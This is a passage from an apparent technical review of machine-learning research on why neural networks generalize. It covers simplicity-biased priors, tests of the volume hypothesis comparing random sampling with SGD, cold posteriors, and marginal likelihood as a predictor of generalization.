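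The networks had ten layers of 40 units and used the tanh activation, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. Their behavior depends on σ_w, the spread of their random weights. When σ_w is small, a network is in an ordered regime, where two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When σ_w is large, it is in a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences and the simplicity bias weakens. At σ_w = 1, the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network, while at σ_w = 8 the network was in the chaotic regime.

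The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 generalized much better. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. The function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target.

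The chaotic network still has a strong preference for simplicity. Its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. To see why this isn't enough, one has to count functions as well as weigh them. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(-αK), the total probability of complexity K is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(-αK) = 2^((1-α)K)

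When α is 1, the growth in the number of functions with complexity exactly cancels the fall in each function's probability, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution at σ_w = 1. When α is 0.8, a function of complexity 120 is 2^80 times less probable than one of complexity 20, but all the functions of complexity 120 together are 2^20, or about a million, times more probable than all those of complexity 20. Memorizing solutions can therefore be more probable in total than simpler ones because there are so many of them, even when the prior heavily penalizes each one.

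In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity and gradually raised the limit. As the limit rose past the target's complexity, the error on new inputs grew steadily for a learner with no preference among the functions below the limit, but barely changed for the network with σ_w = 1. That network almost never learned a complex function, even when complex functions were available to it.

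### Predicting the posterior from its parts

The Boolean system is small enough to estimate the prior and the likelihood separately and multiply them. As in the analysis of Guess and Check, a function that disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of the inputs fits m randomly chosen training labels with probability of about (1 - ε)^m. A function with four disagreements fits 64 labels about 13% of the time by this formula, and one with 20 disagreements about once in 50,000 attempts. (The formula ignores the fact that training inputs don't repeat. For four disagreements, the exact chance is about 6%.)

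Nobody can add this up over 2^128 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity and used the approximation

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 - ε)^m

where the average covers only the five functions of complexity K that have the fewest disagreements. To find them, they examined every function with up to five disagreements, about 276 million in all, and sampled others. The prior P(K) came from 10^8 random networks. The likelihood term involves no network at all, and the prior involves no data.

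They compared the predictions with the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned, for several targets and training set sizes and for both values of σ_w. The predictions captured the main features of the measured distributions, including the drift toward complex functions at σ_w = 8. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. In the preprint, Mingard and colleagues repeated the test with squared-error loss and added a nearly exact posterior, obtained by training only the last layer of a network 16,384 units wide. The simple formula, this posterior and ordinary training of a much smaller network gave similar distributions for three targets and three training set sizes.

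These experiments go beyond the MNIST result in two ways. The researchers changed the prior and saw the trained networks change with it, an effect that a correlation under a fixed prior can't show. They also found that trained networks agreed with the posterior even when they generalized badly, so the match isn't limited to cases where both methods get nearly everything right.

The test is also coarser because two methods can produce different functions of the same complexity. The spread σ_w confounds the test too, because it determines both the prior and the weights from which training starts. A chaotic network starts at a complex function, so an optimizer that moved to the nearest solution that fits the data might also end at a complex one. In the Bayesian account, the prior and the distribution of starting weights are the same by design, so changing σ_w can't separate their effects. Separating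 them would require starting training from weights that the prior makes unlikely.

Some exceptions in the preprint favor the Bayesian account over a plain appeal to simplicity. One target function on five binary inputs repeated the pattern 1001, which is equivalent to checking whether the last two digits match. This function has a short description, but none of 10^8 random networks produced it, and trained networks generalized poorly on it. They did worse than chance on parity, which is whether the number of ones is even. The prior of the actual network predicts these failures better than the complexity measure does. However, with seven inputs and 100 training examples, the networks learned both functions well.

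The evidence for images is only indirect. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, adding layers or enlarging the weights moved fully connected tanh networks deeper into the chaotic regime and increased their error on new images. On MNIST, larger weights also shifted the prior toward complex functions. Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the likelihoods for systems this large, and they infer from the resemblance to the Boolean results that the same principles apply.

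### Finite networks and rare functions

The MNIST comparison uses the posterior of an infinitely wide network, but the trained networks have 1,024 units per layer. In the study's only direct check, Mingard and colleagues ran Guess and Check on Valle-Pérez and colleagues' seven-input network, with 10^10 draws and 32 training inputs. The frequencies with which SGD found each function correlated with the posterior probabilities and had a similar order of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, the most likely function was roughly twice as probable under SGD as under the posterior. Because that function dominated, even this modest difference could noticeably affect the average error. The check covers only fairly simple targets, because random draws would almost never fit the labels of a complex one. Sampling larger finite networks requires other ways to fit them without gradient descent.

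The counting method also can't measure posterior probabilities much below one in a million from a million draws, because we can compare a function's two frequencies only if it appears in both samples. In the MNIST experiment, 2.30% of SGD's probability lay on functions missing from the posterior sample, while only 0.04% of the posterior's lay on functions missing from the SGD sample. SGD thus seems to reach functions with low posterior probability more often than Bayesian sampling would. We can't tell from the counts whether the excess for a given function in that 2.30% is a factor of ten or a factor of a billion.

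A network that had purely memorized its training digits would get about 50 of the 100 test images wrong. No function with that many errors appears in the MNIST comparison. Mingard and colleagues estimated posterior probabilities for functions with every number of errors by flipping test labels at random and applying their approximation. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially as errors increased, fast enough to outweigh the growing number of functions at each error count. The estimates added up to about 0.1 instead of 1, which they consider good enough to establish the trend. They could not measure the same curve for SGD and say they can only conjecture that it has the same shape.

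They also acknowledge that they needed tasks with low error, because otherwise the runs would produce too many different functions for any to recur. They expect that the optimizer's bias may be larger where errors are more common. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results, but for larger sets they have to rely on errors being approximately independent.

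### Whether a factor of ten is small

One can accept the correlation and still doubt that SGD contributes little. The evidence is mostly scatter plots on logarithmic axes, where a point that looks close to the diagonal may still represent probabilities that differ several-fold. These plots establish that the architecture has a strong bias, but concluding that the optimizer's bias is weak also requires an estimate of how much SGD's probabilities differ from the posterior's.

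The average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about 10^-30, so a function with 1% of the posterior is 10^28 times as probable as average. SGD typically changes a function's probability by less than a factor of ten. By this rough estimate, the prior contributes 28 orders of magnitude and the optimizer at most one. This seems to explain well why networks don't pick functions at random. It explains less when a generalizing and a memorizing solution are about equally probable, as they were in the 128-input example after 20 labels, because a factor of ten turns even odds into 10 to 1.

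Another doubt is that SGD enters the region of zero training error from outside and stops near its edge, while random draws can land anywhere inside. This may matter less than it seems, because most of the volume of a region in a very high-dimensional space lies close to its boundary. Mingard and colleagues also let some runs continue for 64 more passes with no training errors. With cross-entropy loss, this lowered Adam's error from 2.20% to about 1.73% and reduced the scatter around the posterior. Longer training might still make the particular biases of gradient descent more visible in much larger networks, and experiments on small classifiers can't show whether it does.

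Mingard and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes show double descent, although no one trains them with SGD. In double descent, error rises as a model becomes barely large enough to fit its data, then falls again as the model grows further. Their observation counters another argument that SGD and the posterior must differ, which is that random sampling could not reproduce double descent.

The match depends on suitable random starting weights. If every weight in a deep ReLU network starts at zero, all hidden units in a layer get the same gradient, and repeated runs won't sample anything like the posterior.

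### Which kind of simplicity

The most persistent disagreement is about what "simple" means. Lempel-Ziv complexity applies to strings of zeros and ones, while images and most other inputs vary continuously. Turning continuous inputs into a finite list discards the distances between them, which may be what matters. A Gaussian process favors similar outputs on nearby inputs, which is enough to interpolate between training examples but isn't the same as favoring short programs.

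Different measures of complexity tend to agree, which supports the Boolean measurements. Mingard and colleagues found the same contrast between the ordered and chaotic networks using Lempel-Ziv complexity, the balance of zeros and ones, and the size of the smallest logical formula. But all three measures treat a function as a finite table of outputs, so we can't infer from their agreement what happens when the distances between inputs matter.

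A function can have a short program but a low prior probability under a given network. Copying a string of bits, for example, takes almost no code. But a fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd examples will tend to fail on even ones, because the last digit was always 1 in training and nothing in the architecture makes the network treat that digit like the others. A network that applied the same weights at every position would treat all the digits alike, so its prior would give much more probability to copying, even though the length of the program is the same for both networks.

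## Fitting networks without gradient descent

According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weights that fit a training set also generalize. If so, a network with weights drawn at random from those that fit should be about as accurate as one trained with SGD. Theorems such as Madhow and Wang's show that random draws can have low error under certain conditions, but not whether SGD does better. Mingard and colleagues compared random draws with SGD, but mostly used posterior samples from an infinitely wide network. Other researchers have sampled networks of finite size and compared their test accuracy with that of networks trained with SGD.

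### Guess and Check on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used Guess and Check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly from between -1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR10 using between 2 and 32 training images. The training sets had to be this small because guessing all 32 binary labels correctly at random takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

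In slides presenting the work, Chiang and colleagues point out that this network can fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks they found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They concluded that the volume of good solutions is enough to explain generalization when there is little data.

However, they compared only networks with similar training loss, after correcting for the size of the weights. Some correction is needed because multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by ten also multiplies its outputs by ten, which lowers the loss without changing any label. For example, increasing the correct class's lead from 1 to 10 reduces the usual classification loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. They acknowledge in the slides that SGD would do much better without the matching, because most of the networks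 found by guessing have higher losses.

For the Bayesian account, the relevant comparison is the one without matching on loss, because the posterior P_B(f|S) includes every network that labels the training images correctly, whatever its loss. If SGD tends to find the low-loss networks among them, that tendency is part of the optimizer's bias, and matching on loss removes it from the comparison.

Chiang and colleagues also tested two other gradient-free methods on larger training sets. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD, which suggests that gradients aren't essential for generalization. But both improve a solution step by step and don't sample by volume, so according to the slides, the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

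### A better starting point for SGD

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that Chiang and colleagues handicapped SGD by starting it from weights between -1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network gets every training image right. The gradients are then tiny, so SGD practically stops while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

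Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and for each method they collected 2,000 networks that fit the images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, while Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, the standard method of scaling the starting weights in each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling the layers of these networks doesn't change the labels they assign.

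The two uniform priors differ only in the scale of the weights and give the same posterior over functions, but SGD's accuracy differs by almost 13 percentage points between them. SGD therefore can't match that posterior at both scales, which is a problem for the claim that SGD samples the posterior. At the scale people normally use, SGD generalizes considerably better than the posterior does.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already fit the training images. Further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained with SGD from ordinary random weights. The training error was zero from the start, so the improvement must have come from SGD moving to other networks that also fit the images. Peleg and Hein conclude that, for tasks this small, the networks that generalize best occupy only a small part of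 the volume of networks that fit the training data.

The architecture still contributes a great deal. Chance accuracy is 50%, random interpolating networks reach about 83%, and properly initialized SGD reaches about 96%. The random networks therefore achieve most of SGD's improvement over chance, but they make more than four times as many errors as SGD.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three architectures. For each setting, they collected 100 fitting networks per method and repeated this with four training subsets, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR10 images.

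Networks trained with SGD generalized better when they were wider. The accuracy of Guess and Check hardly changed with width, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR10 at small widths, and the probability that a random network fit the training data stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found networks with larger margins, where the training images lay further from the decision boundary.

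Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check improves with width, but their result depends on how they corrected the loss. They divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. This norm can grow with width even if the function stays the same. A layer that copies 10 numbers unchanged has a norm of about 3.2, and one that copies 100 has a norm of 10, though neither stretches its input. A wider network may therefore need a larger margin to reach the same corrected loss, which makes the comparison between widths misleading.

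Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how quickly the output can change with the input. At equal values of this loss, Guess and Check did worse as networks got wider. They based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which doesn't require a correction.

Adding layers made Guess and Check less accurate on these small training sets. SGD also got worse or stayed about the same, depending on the task, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Deeper random networks were less likely to fit the training labels, which suggests that their prior gives more weight to complex functions. Deep networks do well with enough data, so Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

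The effect of size also depends on the task. Alexander and colleagues proved that in matrix factorization, Guess and Check gets worse with width and better with depth.

### Measuring volume on larger training sets

Guess and Check can't go much beyond 32 images, but physicists have methods for estimating volumes too small to find by guessing. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of all states that share a property. For a neural network, the property can be a particular combination of training loss and test accuracy. If networks with high test accuracy have the highest entropy among those with low training loss, the volume hypothesis is true for that task.

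*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated such volumes for a small fully connected network that had to separate points on a spiral. At zero training error, the states with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used algorithms from molecular simulation to extend the approach to four tasks. At low training loss, the states with the highest entropy generally outperformed the networks that SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one case it disappeared in wide enough networks. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD but not random sampling. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found an even larger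 advantage in arithmetic tasks.

Yang and colleagues' results are the strongest experimental support for the volume hypothesis, and they seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suggest that both results are right, but for different amounts of training data. With only a few images, many very different networks fit the data, and most of them generalize badly. With more images, the networks that fit may become more similar to each other and to the ones SGD finds.

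### Counting binary networks

To test this idea, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be 1 or -1, so that volume can be measured by counting weight settings. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which allows about 10^22,866 settings. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. For the volume hypothesis, g(D, Q) matters most, where D is the size of the training set, because it counts only interpolating networks, which get every training image right.

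Random guessing would practically never find these networks, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings and gradually learns to spend equal time at every combination of A and Q. Each combination has an estimate of g, initially 1, and a counter for visits. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights. Pakman and colleagues flipped between three and nine.
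2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A', Q'), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Here A' and Q' are the new counts of correct images, and both values of g are the current estimates. If the new combination's estimate is ten times higher, the walk moves there only one time in ten.
4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, initially about 2.718, and add one to its visit counter. This makes the walk less likely to return.
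5. When the counters are nearly equal, reset them, replace f with its square root, and continue with smaller corrections.

The method works because the walk visits each combination at a rate proportional to its true count divided by its estimated count. If all the visit rates are equal, the estimates must be proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 halvings had reduced the logarithm of f from 1 to 2^-17. The estimates are only relative, but they are enough to find the test accuracy at which g(D, Q) peaks. The counts fall off so quickly on either side that a random interpolating network will almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak.

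Even so, the calculation is slow, because every step requires measuring accuracy on the full training and test sets. Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a 10-point range around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk for each window on its own graphics processor, and let walks in neighboring windows swap networks. The longest calculation took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

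For comparison, they trained the same architectures with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous version of each weight for the gradient updates and uses only its sign in the network. The table shows test accuracy for random interpolating networks and for SGD, with the gap in percentage points in brackets. The deeper model has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden layer.

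| Data and model | 30 training images: random, SGD | 300 training images: random, SGD | 600 training images: random, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5%, 55.9% (27.4) | 66.6%, 78.3% (11.7) | 75.0%, 81.7% (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5%, 46.2% (16.7) | 70.5%, 77.0% (6.5) | 72.9%, 80.0% (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9%, 58.0% (27.1) | 68.7%, 83.6% (14.9) | 77.1%, 87.3% (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7%, 56.3% (24.6) | 62.1%, 69.4% (7.3) | 67.3%, 75.7% (8.4) |
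| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4%, 49.9% (17.5) | 61.5%, 67.6% (6.1) | 65.6%, 72.4% (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4%, 59.0% (25.6) | 62.0%, 76.9% (14.9) | 68.1%, 79.8% (11.7) |

The gap shrinks substantially between 30 and 300 images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrinks further in three rows and grows slightly in the other three. The increases are about one percentage point or less, which is small compared with the variation between SGD runs, so they may be noise. Still, they don't provide evidence that the gap is approaching zero.

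Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, beat random sampling by a wider margin than SGD did in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Noise from small batches therefore can't be the main source of the advantage. On MNIST with the base model, full-batch training reached 58.7% accuracy with 30 images, 83.2% with 300 and 88.5% with 600.

For this model, whether the advantage of gradient descent shrinks depends on the measure. As the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, the accuracy gap between full-batch training and random sampling falls from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but the random networks go from making 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones to 2.2 times as many. The gap may have narrowed partly because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the error ratio fall, which is better evidence for Pakman and colleagues'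 explanation.

### What the binary experiment leaves open

Training set size may not be the only reason the earlier studies disagree. Even with 600 images, Pakman and colleagues found that SGD did better than random sampling in every comparison, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found that high-entropy states did better than SGD. The experiments also differ in that Yang and colleagues sorted networks by training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network with zero training errors. The architecture, type of weights and tuning of SGD could also affect which method does better.

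Networks with binary weights lack some features of ordinary networks that may be important. Continuous weights can be very small or exactly cancel one another, and a region of good solutions can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The scale of the starting weights, which made a large difference to SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiment, also has a different role when the network uses only their signs. The largest training set contained 600 images, 1% of the MNIST training set, so the experiment can't establish whether the gap closes, levels off or reverses with more data.

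Research on even simpler binary networks suggests why gradient descent might keep an advantage. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews the binary perceptron, a single unit with weights of 1 or -1. Most of its solutions are unlike the ones that learning algorithms find. The algorithms can reach rare, dense clusters of solutions, and the solutions there generalize significantly better than typical ones.

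Physicists study these clusters by giving each solution a weight of N^y, where N is the number of solutions within a certain distance of it, counting itself. When y is zero, every solution counts equally, as in Guess and Check. Suppose there are 10^12 isolated solutions and one cluster of 10^6 solutions that are all within that distance of each other. At y = 0, a random draw lands in the cluster about once in a million times. At y = 1, it is equally likely to land in the cluster or on an isolated solution, and at y = 2 the cluster is favored by a million to one.

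If training tends to end in such crowded neighborhoods, a count of all the solutions will poorly predict which one it reaches. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) similarly reports that these rare solutions attract a large class of local algorithms, whereas other states trap Monte Carlo samplers. The effect may extend beyond binary weights, since researchers have found rare, very wide minima alongside far more numerous narrow ones in shallow networks with continuous weights. How much this contributes to the gap in Pakman and colleagues' networks is unknown.

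### Posteriors that work better cold

Researchers can also sample the weights of larger networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that includes Langevin dynamics. In the long run, these methods sample each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a refined version of Langevin dynamics with small batches to sample a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR10 and a text network on IMDb film reviews. They averaged the predictions of many sampled networks, and this posterior average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, even though such an average often beats a single network. For example, if three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

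Predictions improved when Wenzel and colleagues cooled the posterior. They sampled weights w with probability proportional to

exp(-U(w)/T)

where U is the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, and T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. At T = 0.1, odds of 3 to 1 between two settings become 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. This is like having seen each training example ten times, with a correspondingly sharper prior. On CIFAR10, accuracy was much better below T = 0.1 than at T = 1, and the cooled average beat SGD even at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

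A poor sampler could produce this result, so Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior. Its results closely matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method, and both methods predicted best at T = 1, as expected when the prior is right. The researchers concluded that existing samplers were accurate enough and that the cold posterior effect probably had another cause, possibly the prior or the likelihood.

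### Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on similar networks and the same two datasets. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding across a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. After each slide, an accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. Every gradient uses the full training set, so there is no batch noise. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, and the researchers used 512 of Google's specialized processors.

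At T = 1, with no need for cooling, the averaged predictions were significantly better than those of standard training and better than those of a deep ensemble, which averages several independently trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues found similar performance across three families of prior over the weights and across different prior scales, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the exact distribution of the weights.

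They attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, such as flipped or cropped ones. Their own runs didn't use it. Augmentation gives the network more information than the original images contain, but a likelihood that counts each image once doesn't reflect this, and lowering the temperature can partly compensate. Wenzel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which augmentation approximately justified a temperature of 1/5. This explanation is less convincing for the film reviews, since flipping and cropping have no obvious equivalent for text.

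*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common priors assume much more label noise than carefully labeled datasets contain, an explanation that could also apply to text. In regression with Gaussian noise, dividing the log-likelihood by T has the same effect as multiplying the assumed noise variance by T. A cold posterior may therefore represent the reasonable belief that relabeling the same pictures would change little. For Gaussian process regression, every temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior with a modified prior, but the equivalence isn't exact for classification.

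Later research has also considered whether the cold posterior effect comes from how people select the data, since datasets often include only examples whose labels are easy to agree on. Another proposed cause is underfitting. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites a paper titled "If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect." These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the effect.

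The dispute bears only indirectly on the volume hypothesis. At T = 1, the posterior that Wenzel and colleagues sampled can include networks that misclassify some training examples, while Guess and Check rejects any such network. Both Monte Carlo studies also evaluated the averaged predictions of many networks, which can be more accurate than a single trained network even if a typical sample from the same posterior is not.

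Izmailov and colleagues checked whether separate runs of their sampler agreed. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR10 and 98% on the film reviews, the variation between runs was barely larger than the variation within them. Some weights, however, differed greatly between runs. The sampler therefore seems to have explored functions much better than weights, though all the runs could still have missed the same region.

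The comparison with deep ensembles comes closer to testing whether training samples the posterior, because an ensemble averages over independent training runs. The ensemble's predictions differed noticeably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but were about as close to them as a standard Langevin sampler's were. The Bayesian networks were accurate on ordinary test images but did surprisingly badly when the test data differed systematically from the training data.

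### What a gap in accuracy reveals

If SGD sampled exactly from the posterior, its average accuracy would equal the posterior's, so a reliable gap rules out an exact match. The size of the gap also sets a minimum difference between the two distributions over functions, because moving 1% of the probability from some functions to others can change average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Peleg and Hein's 13.5-point gap for 16 images therefore means that at least 13.5% of SGD's probability lies on functions that are more likely under SGD than under the posterior.

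The true difference could be much larger, especially when the posterior is concentrated around one level of accuracy. Suppose the test accuracy of random interpolating networks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Networks seven points above the average would then be about 4 × 10^10 times less common than those at the peak. If more training data halved the standard deviation, they would be about 10^42 times less common.

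Pakman and colleagues found that their curves became sharper with more data for every model and dataset. As data increases, SGD might therefore get closer to the posterior's average accuracy while finding networks that are increasingly rare under the posterior. This would seriously undermine the claim about frequencies, although it might not matter to someone who only wants to know how much accuracy the architecture provides.

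Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two methods choose the same functions. Two networks that each get 90 out of 100 test images right can disagree on as many as 20 of them. Even networks that agree on every test case can differ in their weights, and this may affect how they behave after further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes such a case in networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The researchers made the networks memorize new, noisy data and then retested them on the original task. High-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%.

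## Marginal likelihood and solution volume as predictors of generalization

Bayesian theory suggests two measures that could indicate whether a trained network memorizes or generalizes, without training or sampling thousands of others. One is the marginal likelihood of the training set, also called the evidence. The other is the volume of weights that compute the same or nearly the same function as the trained network. If the Bayesian account is right, both should be smaller for a network that has to memorize its data than for one that fits its data by a simple rule.

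### The evidence for a single minimum

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Samuel Smith and Quoc Le approximate the evidence from one minimum of the training cost. The cost C is the total loss on the training set plus a weight decay penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights. If the cost is shaped like a bowl around the minimum, then

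-log P(S) ≈ C + ½ Σ log(h_i / γ)

where h_i is the curvature of the cost in direction i and γ is the strength of the weight decay. The sum reflects how small a share of the prior fits the data about as well as the minimum does. Suppose ten directions have a curvature of 100γ and the rest have a curvature of γ. In each of the ten, the good weights cover a tenth of the prior's width, so together they fill 10^-10 of the prior, and the sum adds 23 to -log P(S). A sharp minimum therefore has less evidence than a broad one unless it fits the data enough better to compensate.

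The ratio h_i / γ, unlike curvature alone, doesn't depend on the units of the weights, because changing the units multiplies h_i and γ by the same factor.

Smith and Le tested the formula on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their training set had 800 MNIST images, half zeros and half ones, and the model had 785 parameters. With weak weight decay, it could memorize random labels perfectly. They compared its evidence with that of a null model that gives every label a probability of one half, for which -log P(S) is 800 log 2, or about 555. The classifier had less evidence than the null model on random labels at every strength of weight decay, but more on true labels over a range of strengths. Its evidence on true labels peaked at the strength that gave the lowest loss on new images.

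In this small model, the evidence, which is computed from the training set alone, could thus distinguish real labels from noise. But low evidence doesn't always mean that a model has memorized. When weight decay was weak, the evidence was below the null model's even for the true labels, although the classifier labeled new images accurately. Its loss on new images was high because its predictions were overconfident.

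Smith and Le couldn't compute the evidence for deep networks because that would require the curvature of the loss in millions of directions. They instead cite a finding that the largest curvature rises when deep networks train on random labels, which fits the theory but isn't a measurement of the evidence. Approximating the loss around a minimum as a bowl also fails in flat directions, which is why singular learning theory replaces this approximation with the local learning coefficient.

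Smith and Le also used the formula to predict the effect of batch size. The gradient pulls the weights toward deep minima and batch noise pushes them toward broad ones, so an intermediate amount of noise should work best. In a small network trained on MNIST, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. Since they didn't measure the Bayesian evidence in these runs, other explanations of why noise helps could fit the result equally well.

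### Marginal likelihood and training speed

The marginal likelihood can also be written as a series of predictions. If D_1 to D_n are the training examples in some order, the rules of probability give

log P(S) = log P(D_1) + log P(D_2 | D_1) + ... + log P(D_n | D_1, ..., D_(n-1))

The log marginal likelihood, log P(S), is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each example after learning from the previous ones. The negative of each log probability is the loss on an example the model hasn't seen yet, so -log P(S) is the area under a learning curve.

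In the 128-input example, the loss is about 1 bit for each of the first labels, because the learner can only guess. When the labels follow the rule, the loss totals 19 bits over the first 20 labels and rises by only 1 bit over the next 44. The total of 20 bits matches the marginal likelihood of 2^-20. When the labels contradict the rule, the learner keeps guessing, and the loss over 64 labels totals 64 bits.

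*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to explain why networks that train quickly often generalize well. It defines training speed as the number of examples a model needs to form an accurate posterior. A model that learns quickly predicts well after a few examples, so its total loss tends to be low and its marginal likelihood high.

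For linear models, gradient descent from random starts can sample the posteriors needed to estimate the log marginal likelihood, log P(S). Lyle and colleagues train on the first few examples, record the loss on the next one, add that example to the training set and repeat. The summed losses give a lower bound on log P(S), and averaging the predictions of several models at each step tightens the bound. The method also works for infinitely wide networks trained with He and colleagues' correction, although the prior is then the one defined by the neural tangent kernel.

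That guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary training, so Lyle and colleagues tested a substitute, the sum of the losses on the batches during SGD. Among small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, those with a lower sum also had a lower test loss. When several networks were trained together with a layer that combined their outputs, SGD gave more weight to the ones that generalized better. Lyle and colleagues consider these results preliminary. After the first pass through the data, the network has already trained on every batch, so a low loss no longer shows that it can predict new examples, and a network that memorized quickly would also have a low sum.

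### When the prior predicts badly but the trained model predicts well

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) object in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, whereas generalization depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. A model with a vague prior can learn quickly from a few examples and then predict very well, but its early losses still count in full toward the marginal likelihood. In the 128-input example, 19 of the 20 bits come from the first 20 labels, so they are weak evidence of the learner's accuracy after 64 labels.

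In Lotfi and colleagues' simplest counterexample, a model estimates the mean of a Gaussian. Making an already wide prior 1,000 times wider barely changes the predictions, because the data determine the mean, but it divides the marginal likelihood by about 1,000. Lotfi and colleagues also constructed a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place. It fitted the data worse and learned more slowly than a model with a vague prior, but had a higher marginal likelihood. This contradicts Lyle and colleagues' claim that faster learners have a higher marginal likelihood, which holds only if the models start with similar losses.

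In another counterexample, two models fit 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. One model includes all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three. The nine-frequency model matched the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the simpler model, which gives odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favor of the worse model. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onward, but its poor early predictions kept its log marginal likelihood lower until there were almost 300 points. With a prior under which high frequencies were likely to be weak, as they were in the true curve, it predicted well on both small and large datasets. The problem was therefore the vague prior, not the number of frequencies.

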